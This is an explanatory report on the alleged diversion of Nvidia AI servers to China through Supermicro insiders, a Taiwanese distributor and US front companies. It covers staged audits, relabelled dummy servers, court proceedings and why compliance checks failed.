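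Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied, and further orders followed within days. But according to Gerut, Supermicro's compliance worker was away from the site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes one auditor as absent, so others may have stayed. If no one from compliance was present, the figure of 2,107 may have come from the people the audit was meant to check.

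Keeping the servers in storage should also have raised a question. AI servers lose value quickly, and a company that buys them for its own use normally wants them in a data centre earning money. At an assumed $300,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth more than $600 million. A company might have an innocent reason to keep that much equipment in boxes, such as a delayed data centre. But storage also rules out a quick check with Nvidia's software, which only works when the servers are switched on.

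In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. On 18 December (the day before the inspection, according to EconoTimes), surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker in a rented warehouse unpacking some of the dummies from August, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the dummies back in Supermicro boxes. Sun then allegedly met the officer, introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm, and answered questions.

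Prosecutors have not publicly explained why the dummies needed new stickers. The officer may have been coming to look for particular serial numbers that the August stickers did not match. If so, BIS's use of serial numbers made the deception harder, since two people had to spend time relabelling the dummies in front of a camera, but the officer was still relying on stickers.

It is unclear whether the staging fooled the officer. The Justice Department calls it an "attempt" to pass the inspection. Liang (2026) went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, telling stakeholders that the schemes had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". That claim would suit Supermicro, because its own failure looks more excusable if the government was fooled too.

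### What a count of labels can prove

Counting 2,107 labels shows only that this many labels are in the building. Comparing each label's number with the seller's list also shows that they are the right labels, but neither method shows what the labels are attached to. The table gives the result of a label check in several situations, assuming that the inspector has the seller's full list.

| What has happened to the servers | If the inspector only counts | If the inspector matches every serial number |
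|---|---|---|
| 50 left the site with their labels on | Count is 50 short | 50 numbers are missing |
| 50 left, and 50 other servers took their places | Nothing looks wrong | 50 numbers are missing and 50 are unfamiliar |
| 50 left, and replicas carry copies of one genuine label | Nothing looks wrong | One number appears repeatedly and others are missing |
| All left, and replicas carry the original labels | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
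| All are present, but somebody has taken the GPUs out | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
| All are present and intact, but leave the next day | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |

A missing label is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a full set of labels is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence is weaker the more easily a dishonest customer could produce a full set.

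Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compliance team thinks there is a 30% chance that a customer is diverting servers. Honest customers pass a label check 95% of the time and otherwise fail because of lost stickers or bad lists. If diverters cannot make replicas, perhaps 5% of them pass, and a pass should lower the team's estimate from 30% to about 2%. But if diverters can make replicas and 90% of them pass, the estimate should fall only to 29%, so the team has learned almost nothing from sending people to another country to check.

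The team may wrongly treat the second case like the first. Supermicro's compliance staff had grounds for doubt before August 2025, and prosecutors allege that the orders continued afterwards. An audit like this can be worse than none if it gives a company a reason to release shipments it would otherwise have held.

Checking servers against the company's assembly records should have been a better test than checking their stickers, since a replica would have contained none of the GPUs listed in the records. If all the real servers were gone, opening and switching on almost any one unit would have exposed the scheme. Even if only half of the 2,107 units were dummies, an inspector who tested ten at random would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking ten real ones. This only works if the inspector chooses which ten to test.

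The December visit added less assurance than a second inspection should, because the same trick could defeat both. Company-1 controlled the building on both occasions, had time to prepare, and allegedly used some of the same replicas.

### What exposed the scheme?

The public record does not show how investigators first learned of the alleged diversion. The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation, but neither its New York release nor its headquarters version, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, identifies an informant, a failed audit or a recovered server as the starting point.

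The dates fit several explanations of how the investigation began. The indictment came three months after the December inspection, so the officer may have noticed something wrong in the warehouse. Or BIS may have chosen to inspect Company-1 because it already had suspicions. The surveillance footage could have started the investigation or only supported it, and the Justice Department has not said in either release whose cameras recorded it. The private messages go back to January 2025, but investigators could have obtained them at any time, for example from a phone.

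A former employee's allegations about Supermicro's accounts had prompted a separate Justice Department investigation by late 2024. No public information connects that investigation to Company-1.

Supermicro's public statement suggests that it knew about the investigation of Company-1 before the arrests. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company wrote that it had learned of the indictment that day, but also that it "has been cooperating fully with the government's investigation". It did not say when that cooperation began. If its own compliance team had reported Company-1 to the government, the company would have had strong reason to say so, and so far it has not.

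### Supermicro's reply

Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not accused it of wrongdoing. On the day of the arrests, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In his letter of 24 March, Liang described the company as a victim and wrote that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

The indictment partly supports him, since it describes people working hard to deceive the compliance team. But the company was also paid for the servers. US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit, so being deceived by a director is not a complete defence. Gerut reported in May that the Justice Department might still charge the company, or might treat it more leniently for co-operating and sharing its own investigation's findings.

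That investigation began in April 2026. Scott Angel, the board's lead independent director and a former Deloitte audit partner, ran it with Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultancy AlixPartners to examine the accounts. Supermicro's general counsel, Yitai Hu, led a separate internal review of the export compliance programme.

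Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The investigators had looked at the transactions in the indictment and at those of "a selection" of other customers who bought restricted products. They reported three main findings, and the exact wording of the first two is important:

- They found no evidence that any *current* member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. Liaw was a senior manager until March, so the finding does not cover him.
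- They did not find that the company *directly* sold controlled products to *known* restricted parties or locations. The scheme in the indictment was an indirect sale through a company that appeared to be permitted, so this finding would be true even if every allegation were proved.
- They found no evidence that possible diversion had made the company's published accounts unreliable.

Supermicro also dismissed some employees and took action against others in sales, technical support and business development, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It gave no names or numbers and did not describe what they had done. Technical support may be on the list because its staff might notice if a customer with thousands of servers never asked for help running them, but this is only a guess.

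Those departments do not include compliance, whose staff the company concluded had "acted in good faith" and with management's support. That is hard to reconcile with the allegation that Company-1 was entertaining a compliance worker during the August audit, unless the investigators thought that person was careless rather than dishonest. The "friendly" auditor may have come from another department. A fuller report could have settled both points, but Supermicro published only a short statement, which did not mention Liaw by name. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said that the company "basically said, 'nothing to see here'" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

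Supermicro's board had cleared the company once before. In October 2024 its accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned during an audit and wrote that it could no longer rely on management. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, to investigate. She reviewed 11 export transactions that Ernst & Young had noted and saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get round export controls or knew that products might be diverted. According to the dates in the indictment, servers were going through Company-1 at the time.

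Giordano could have done the work well and still missed the scheme, because a review of 11 transactions can find a scheme only if one of the 11 belongs to it. Even a transaction with Company-1 might have come with convincing papers. Gerut also noted that the company's disclosures about the review discussed Russia but did not mention China. The "no evidence" conclusion was therefore not a finding about the whole business. The 2026 investigation examined Company-1's transactions, but for other customers it too relied on a selection.

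In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. The equipment had gone through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. Supermicro paid about $455,000 in total to three government departments, and the court papers described the fines as sufficient to deter other companies. It had set up an in-house export-control programme before it was formally charged. Prosecutors charged none of the founders in that case. The sums in the new case are thousands of times larger, but the alleged method of selling through a company in a permitted country is much the same.

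Supermicro says its board has adopted all of the new investigation's recommendations and that the independent directors will oversee those not yet carried out. The 2024 recommendations included replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand, but he still had the job 20 months later.

Other investigations continue. In June 2026 it emerged that federal prosecutors in New York had sent Supermicro a grand jury subpoena for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, has demanded documents about customers including Company-1. Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a separate case over servers that a local distributor sold.

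### The pleas and the trial

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on 1 April 2026. Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*.

Sun changed his plea on 8 October. He admitted the three conspiracies charged in the March indictment and a fourth, to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. He must give information and testify if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

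Several outlets had reported Sun's guilty plea by 10 October, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* cited newly unsealed court papers on 9 October. Sun must therefore have first pleaded guilty before 12 November, the date EconoTimes gives for the plea agreement. That date might belong to a revised agreement or to a filing of the same one, but this is unclear from the published reports.

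The plea establishes that Sun took part in a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally, but not that Liaw did. Jurors in an American trial are not allowed to treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof of another's guilt, and Liaw's lawyers can point out that Sun may hope for a lighter sentence in return for helpful testimony. But Sun allegedly organised the dummy servers, met the BIS officer and reported to Liaw on the August audit, so if he testifies, he could explain what Liaw knew about all three.

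The date of Liaw's trial is also uncertain. It was due to start on 2 November 2026. According to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, his lawyer disclosed the grand jury subpoena at a hearing on 10 June and argued that Supermicro's response could produce documents useful to the defence, and the trial was moved to March 2027. In August, Gerut still gave the date as March. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, but didn't say whether that was for the trial. March is the latest trial date that these reports clearly give, but the court may have moved it again.

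## How did servers sold through a Taiwanese distributor reach China?

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese city of Keelung charged nine people over a different set of Supermicro servers. They allege that Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, ordered 130 servers with Nvidia B300 accelerators, which are newer than the B200. Flying Tiger said it would use the servers in Taiwan, but 74 of them allegedly went to buyers in China. At the usual eight accelerators per server, those 74 would hold 592.

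The New York case involves many more servers, but the Keelung indictment shows more of the checks Supermicro and Nvidia make before a sale, and what those checks can miss when a distributor handles the sale. Two of the nine have confessed, but there has been no verdict, so the scheme is still an allegation.

The prosecutors' statement does not give full names, according to Taipei Times (2026), and some surnames repeat. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) identifies the accused by their jobs:

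- Chang was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. He is not the Steven Chang charged in New York.
- Lin and Wang were sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch.
- Lu was chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor.
- Tsai was a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space.
- Chen was president of Flying Tiger.
- Another Wang ran a trading company, Long Wins.
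- Yu ran a customs-clearance company, Chance See International.
- Ho, a friend of Lin, ran Quintai Electronics and faces charges only in a related case about Albatron's money.

Prosecutors say a second man named Chen really ran Flying Tiger. He was still at large in August, and they had not charged him.

### The checks before a sale

Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sells B300 servers only to companies on a whitelist of approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a DIGITIMES report on the indictment. The buyer must also sign an end-user agreement promising not to pass the servers to sanctioned parties. Focus Taiwan adds that the rules forbid resale. For large orders, sales staff and technicians from both Supermicro and Nvidia must visit the site and verify the intended use.

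English-language reports, including Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), say that orders of more than eight servers require a visit. The Chinese wording in the Central News Agency report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) normally means eight or more. An order for 130 servers required a visit under either threshold.

Focus Taiwan describes the whitelist as Nvidia's, while 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, describes it as Supermicro's. If each company assumed that the other had vetted the buyer, perhaps neither looked closely. Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger got onto the list.

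All of these checks come before delivery. The ones DIGITIMES described cover buyers and orders, although it wrote that "a compliance regime designed to track every unit was defeated from the inside". A site visit takes place before the servers arrive, so there are no serial numbers to read. Supermicro should have had the serial numbers of all 130 servers in its assembly records, but reports on the indictment do not mention anyone later looking for the servers.

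### From approval to inspection

According to 葉, the two Chens began in February 2025 by taking control of a company in Japan that could later pass servers on to China. Flying Tiger then got onto the whitelist. In July, after learning that a Chinese buyer wanted AI servers, Chen and others approached Lin, Lu and Tsai.

Lin allegedly told Flying Tiger how Supermicro reviewed such orders, so that it could prepare the documents in advance. He also helped it contact Chang at Nvidia to apply for an allocation of servers. On 8 September, Chen filled in Supermicro's end-user statement, naming Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the place of installation, and promised to obey US export controls.

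Flying Tiger's business was trading servers, so its claim to be the end user of 130 of them should have raised questions, unless it planned to rent out computing power.

Two days later, Chang, Lin, Lu, Chen and Wang of Long Wins went to inspect the Chief Telecom site, along with other Supermicro and Nvidia staff who did not know about the plan. Tsai had allegedly helped make it look as if the servers would run there. Flying Tiger used a price quotation from Chief Telecom in place of a lease. The space it had rented was clearly too small for 130 servers and lacked the power and network capacity to run them.

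At roughly 14 kilowatts each, 130 servers need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Many rented racks supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts, too little for even one of these servers. A genuine lease would normally state how much power the customer had contracted for, but a quotation shows only what the data centre offered to sell.

The honest visitors may have assumed that Chang and Lin had already dealt with this. Chang then emailed senior people at Nvidia to say the check was complete and ask them to approve the order, according to 王. Sending staff from two companies should make an inspection harder to corrupt, since each can notice what the other misses or hides. This helps much less if the managers handling the order at both companies are working together, as prosecutors allege they were.

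### What did the distributor hide from Supermicro?

Lu arranged for Flying Tiger to buy the servers through Albatron, which paid Supermicro in advance on Flying Tiger's behalf. 葉 reports that the aim was to avoid Supermicro's review of where Flying Tiger's money came from. The arrangement would have looked routine, because distributors often give their customers credit. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger did not have enough money and that a Chinese company was the source of the payments.

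In a direct sale, Supermicro's finance staff would have had to consider how a server trader could afford an order worth tens of millions of dollars. They might also have seen the Chinese company's name on a bank transfer. Because the sale went through Albatron, they saw a payment from one of their own distributors instead.

Lu allegedly knew about the Chinese buyers too. After Flying Tiger received its first two servers, its original buyer could not pay, and Lu referred the company to a buyer in China. For the next 64 servers, Wang of Long Wins gave Lu information about another Chinese buyer. 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* names the two buyers as Leading and 元浠 (Yuanxi), a Shanghai company. Reports on the case do not identify the servers' end users.

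Supermicro had Flying Tiger's name and signed statement, and had sent people to the site, so Albatron did not hide the company from it. Two of Supermicro's sales managers allegedly knew the rest. Albatron was therefore most useful for keeping information from Supermicro's honest staff, especially those who check payments. Lin could also have helped with a direct sale, but he would have had to get his colleagues to accept Flying Tiger's finances.

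Wang of Supermicro apparently joined later. Focus Taiwan reports that Wang of Long Wins learned about the servers from him. During the second delivery, Wang of Supermicro hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China, and Lin agreed to share the proceeds with him to avoid exposure. If this is right, he could have warned Supermicro's compliance team in time to stop the third delivery.

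### Three deliveries

| Delivery to Flying Tiger | Servers | Where they went, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 and 64 | 50 to China through Indonesia, 16 directly to China |
| Third | 64 | 8 to China through Japan and Hong Kong; 56 stopped in Taiwan |

Because Supermicro delivered the servers in stages, it had two opportunities to check on the earlier ones before releasing more. The Chens allegedly obtained the second delivery with a false statement. A visit to Chief Telecom before the third delivery should have found 66 servers installed and running. Prosecutors say all 66 went to China, but reports do not give the shipment dates, so some may still have been in Taiwan at that point.

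The second Chen allegedly made US$21,205,531 from reselling the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each. 王 describes this as profit, which is plausible because a B300 server probably costs more than $287,000. A profit that large could have paid for a lot of help, but the reports do not show how much each of the others received.

### The 56 servers that stayed in Taiwan

The remaining 56 servers were due to go to a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the shipment. Prosecutors have not explained what the irregularities were. Eight servers from the same delivery had already gone through Japan, so the recipient may have been the Japanese company that the Chens controlled.

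Little is known about the customs papers either. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* says that the accused falsified customs declarations to get around the manufacturers' controls. A later report, 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*, says that they used forged export documents to disguise the servers' origin. A false origin might have made the shipments less conspicuous, though they would still have needed an American licence. Yu's company could have prepared such papers, but the main accounts of the indictment do not describe what Yu did.

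Supermicro had a statement that the servers would stay in Taiwan, so any export declaration for them, even an accurate one, was a sign of trouble. But customs officers would not normally have such statements from Supermicro's files, and Supermicro would not see another company's export declarations.

The investigation may have begun by chance. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that it grew out of a Taiwanese coast guard drugs case. Supermicro told the Associated Press that its co-operation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Both could be true if the drugs case led investigators to the traders and Supermicro then helped them identify the insiders. The whitelist, the end-user statement and the site visit played no part in either account.

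### The Taiwanese charges

Prosecutors describe the exports as illegal. However, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, sending these servers from Taiwan to China was not directly illegal in Taiwan, although American rules still applied. The reported charges therefore concern the deception, not breaches of export law.

Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. In Taiwan, someone who manages another's affairs commits breach of trust by violating their duty, for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and damaging the other's interests. The offence carries up to five years in prison. Chang and the two Supermicro managers owed such a duty to their employers. Taiwanese law can also treat outsiders such as Chen, who owed no such duty, as joint offenders if they took part.

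This treats Nvidia and Supermicro as victims, even though they were paid for their products. The defendants might argue that their employers lost nothing. Prosecutors said the scheme had increased companies' compliance costs and damaged Taiwan's international image. The claim about compliance costs may help them show harm to the two companies.

The related case is about money taken from Albatron, the distributor. Ho allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu to hide the flow of illicit proceeds, and about NT$39.16 million (roughly US$1.2 million) left the company. Ho, Lin and Lu are charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. The offence carries three to ten years in prison, so it could bring a longer sentence than sending the servers to China.

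### Replies and progress of the case

Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. They call Chang the key figure in releasing the servers and say he hid Flying Tiger's lack of money and the Chinese source of its payments. They also say he was evasive about the orders and tried to shift responsibility. He therefore seems to dispute at least part of their account, but the main reports on the indictment do not include his version.

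Ho and Lu confessed in full and co-operated, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. Lu could be an important witness, because he dealt with Flying Tiger, Supermicro's staff and the people who found the Chinese buyers. A Taiwanese court cannot convict on a confession alone, so prosecutors will need documents or other testimony to support what he told them.

Nvidia said it would work with the authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that Supermicro said it was co-operating and was not itself a target of the investigation. Huang had earlier publicly criticised Supermicro's compliance programme and urged the company to improve it. The indictment makes it harder to direct that criticism at Supermicro alone, since prosecutors say an Nvidia manager got the order approved.

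The investigation had moved from the trading companies to their suppliers. On 29 June, prosecutors searched Albatron, Chief Telecom and Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in Taiwan, then asked a court to detain three people, according to *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). They searched Chang's home and office in late July. 三立新聞網's *美超微案風暴擴大⋯輝達也爆內鬼！涉偷渡「高階AI伺服器赴中」遭收押* reported that his detention brought the number in custody to seven.

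In early September, investigators were still looking for other accomplices and trying to find out whether Chinese officials had been involved. In November, after foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help with the case, the Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about any such request.

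## How do front companies and small resellers obtain the hardware?

Most would-be smugglers have no insider at Supermicro or Nvidia, so they have to buy as ordinary customers, usually through a small American company that hides who the hardware is for. The US Justice Department has announced five cases of this kind since August 2025. A Houston company called Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty in one of them. The charges in the other four are still allegations.

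| Case | Seller | Declared buyer or user | Route to China | Hardware and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Bitworks, a dealer in Alabama | Janford, supposedly a property company | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten machines with H100s stopped; $3.89 million received |
| Hao Global, Houston | Lenovo | A user in the United States, then a Thai AI company | Singapore and Hong Kong; later New York warehouses and Canada | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s, for about $160 million |
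| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Unclear | Companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Freight forwarders in both countries | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | Probably Supermicro | Two Thai companies, one after the other | Thailand (planned) | 750 servers for about $170 million, then a second order; none delivered |
| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles area | Unclear | Permitted users abroad | Malaysia and Singapore | Servers worth over $300 million |

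The dollar figures measure different things. Janford's figure is money that arrived from China, while EarthMade's is the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China. The Houston and Atlanta figures mostly represent orders that the buyers never paid for in full.

### Buying from a seller that believed the story

The Wire China reconstructed Hsu's purchases from court papers. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, each holding eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's American compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

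A sale to an American user needs no export licence, so this lie removed the question that an export compliance team spends most of its time on. Lenovo described the deal to The Wire China as a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

There were still warning signs. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". Such a company could hardly have been the user of $10.8 million worth of accelerators. It was also buying bare boards instead of working servers. The Wire China's account mentions no attempt by Lenovo to contact the supposed user. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,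 told the magazine that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have checked more thoroughly. Lenovo replied that its compliance programme is rigorous and that it has co-operated fully with the authorities.

Hsu's next order was five times larger. In January 2025 he put down a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, and named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The actual buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. Lenovo agreed to deliver the order in three parts. The first 32 boards left its distribution centre in February, but BIS agents stopped them in Atlanta.

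News reports usually give the size of the scheme as $160 million. That figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* and covers everything that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu paid Lenovo $53 million and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The government also says it seized more than $50 million worth in the wider investigation. The chips that reached China and the seized hardware are together worth about twice what Hsu paid, so either much of the seized hardware came from other sellers or the government valued it at a higher price. A vendor in Massachusetts supplied at least two of the consignments that investigators later traced to the same ring, so other sellers are a real possibility.

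### Buying from a seller that allegedly knew

In the Tampa case, prosecutors say the dealer, Brian Raymond, was part of the plan. He supplied Nvidia GPUs through his Alabama electronics company to Janford Realtor. The U.S. Department of Justice says Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford, which never took part in a property deal. Fortune (2025) reported that Ho, Li and Jing Chen, who was also charged, first found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

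A property company trying to buy data-centre GPUs is a clear example of BIS's warning signs. Ho may have seen the problem too. He tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. But warning signs only help if the seller is willing to heed them, and Raymond allegedly knew where the GPUs were going.

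Raymond's own suppliers had much less information. His company, Bitworks, sold AI hardware from several makers, and OODA Loop reports that it acquired the restricted machines legally. A supplier that checked on Bitworks would have found a working dealer in Huntsville with a plausible reason to buy A100s. To find Janford, the supplier would have had to ask Bitworks for its customers' names, then either look them up or trust what Bitworks said about them.

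Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China in two exports. According to Gerut, law enforcement stopped the next two exports, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

### An order that two companies stopped

A year earlier, three men told much the same lie as Hsu, but it failed. Tommy Shad English ran an IT distributor in Georgia, Matthew Kelly had a New York company that offered systems integration and advice to start-ups, and Stanley Yi Zheng had a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, they began working together in May 2023 to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them on to China.

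The complaints do not name the seller. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched the model number on a purchase order to a Supermicro server, so the seller was probably Supermicro. The chip supplier was evidently Nvidia, whose spokesperson told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

The seller asked for information about English's company, its customers and its revenue. When Kelly passed on the request in June 2023, English allegedly replied that he had faked the material weeks before. In October he ordered 750 servers for a Thai company, 600 of them with controlled chips, and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. In January 2024 he sent the seller more than $20 million.

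What gave the group away was an email. The seller had told English that a compliance review was coming, and he asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. On 26 January the seller wrote back with its doubts:

- Zheng's company was in China.
- It was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company, the supposed buyer, was among the people copied in.
- American companies may not sell such servers to businesses or users with headquarters in China.

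In early February, Nvidia also reviewed the order. Its staff tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. They told the server maker about their suspicions, and it put the order on hold and refunded the money.

CRN reports that that order was for 232 servers at $266,330 each, or $61,788,560 in total, on a purchase order dated 29 December 2023. The Justice Department says the October order was for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Neither explains the difference. The 232 servers may have been a first instalment, or the group may have reduced the order. A $20 million payment would be about a third of the smaller total, a more usual deposit than 12% of the larger one.

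The seller was lucky that English copied in a man with a company in Hong Kong. A more careful buyer would have invented a Thai manager, with his own email address, to answer the questions. Nvidia's check did not depend on that mistake. To pass it, the group would have needed someone in Thailand who could talk convincingly about a data centre, and ideally a real one to show. The staged sites in the New York and Keelung cases suggest this is possible, but insiders allegedly helped with both. Here the staff at both companies seem to have been honest, and neither company had to send anyone to Thailand to find that something was wrong.

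The refusal delayed the group but apparently didn't cost it any money. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to recruit partners, including some who could "act as a pass through partner for customers in China". Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Kelly answered that he had already told other people.

In April, English went back to the same seller, named a second Thai company and signed another end-user certificate. The Justice Department says he wanted 500 servers, while CRN says he wanted 500 H100 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 servers. That deal also failed. The published accounts do not explain why, but the seller had refunded an order from English two months before, which probably hurt his chances. A different seller might never have heard of him, just as other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped.

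Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows "our due diligence process works well". The process did work on this order, but refused orders are weak evidence of how many others get through. Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo went through eight months after the refund.

### False destinations and false labels

After obtaining the hardware, a front company still has to get it out of the country. The simplest way is to declare a destination that needs no licence. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly did this through ALX Solutions, a company in a Los Angeles suburb. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the illegal exports ran from October 2022, when BIS issued its broad chip controls, to July 2025.

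PC Gamer reports that at least 20 shipments before December 2024 were meant for clients in China. The paperwork listed Singapore or Malaysia as the destination. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so the shipments looked valid when they left the United States, according to EconoTimes. They went to freight forwarders, which is another of BIS's warning signs, but forwarders also receive many legitimate shipments.

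A smuggler can also lie about the goods. According to the charges, one ALX shipment at the end of 2024 was "falsely labelled" and contained GPUs that needed a licence for China. A false label would have been unnecessary if Singapore had really been the final destination, but it would make sense if the sender feared that an accurate one would attract attention.

The Houston ring took this furthest. After BIS stopped his boards in Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who provided IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, allegedly directed the workers there through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. They opened the boxes and covered the barcodes and Nvidia's name with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five relabeled batches. The export papers listed them as "adapters",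 and they left for Canada, probably on their way to China.

This hides the unit-level record where people would normally look for it. A customs officer who opened a box would find a part from an unknown company and no serial number to send to Nvidia. But the original labels were still underneath, so an officer who peeled off a sticker could have identified the part, as could one who knew what an H100 baseboard looks like.

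EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, and others allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 by submitting documents that named permitted users and destinations, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, close to the price on English's purchase order. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

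### Who paid for the servers?

The payments were harder to disguise than the goods. According to the complaint quoted by The Washington Times (2025), ALX never received a payment from the companies it was supposedly exporting to. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024.

EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have little reason to buy that many servers for themselves. Janford received $3.89 million from China by wire transfer. Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, but through intermediaries in several Asian countries.

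In January 2025, Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Anyone who saw both transfers would have understood that Hao Global was buying for Fortune Global, but Lenovo saw only the second. Hsu's bank could have seen both, but it had no particular reason to know what Lenovo thought the order was for.

Comparing the payer with the declared user helps a seller only when a front company carelessly lets the real buyer pay directly. It doesn't help when the front company pays from its own bank account, as Albatron allegedly did when it paid in advance in Taiwan. Asking a small customer how it is funding a large order might be more useful. Hao Global, for example, would have struggled to explain how it could fund a $55.6 million purchase from its own accounts.

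### How did investigators find out?

In at least two of the five cases, someone tipped off the authorities. In early 2024, BIS received an anonymous email about English's company, with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. The tipster must have had access to the messages, and so may have worked at one of the companies involved. In the Houston case, agents "received information" in early May 2025 about pallets of China-bound Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse.

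Two days after the New Jersey tip came in, BIS sent an undercover agent to the warehouse, and agents then quietly took the GPUs away. Gong and his associates apparently thought that thieves had them. On 20 May somebody connected to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the GPUs, on condition that a team could inspect them first.

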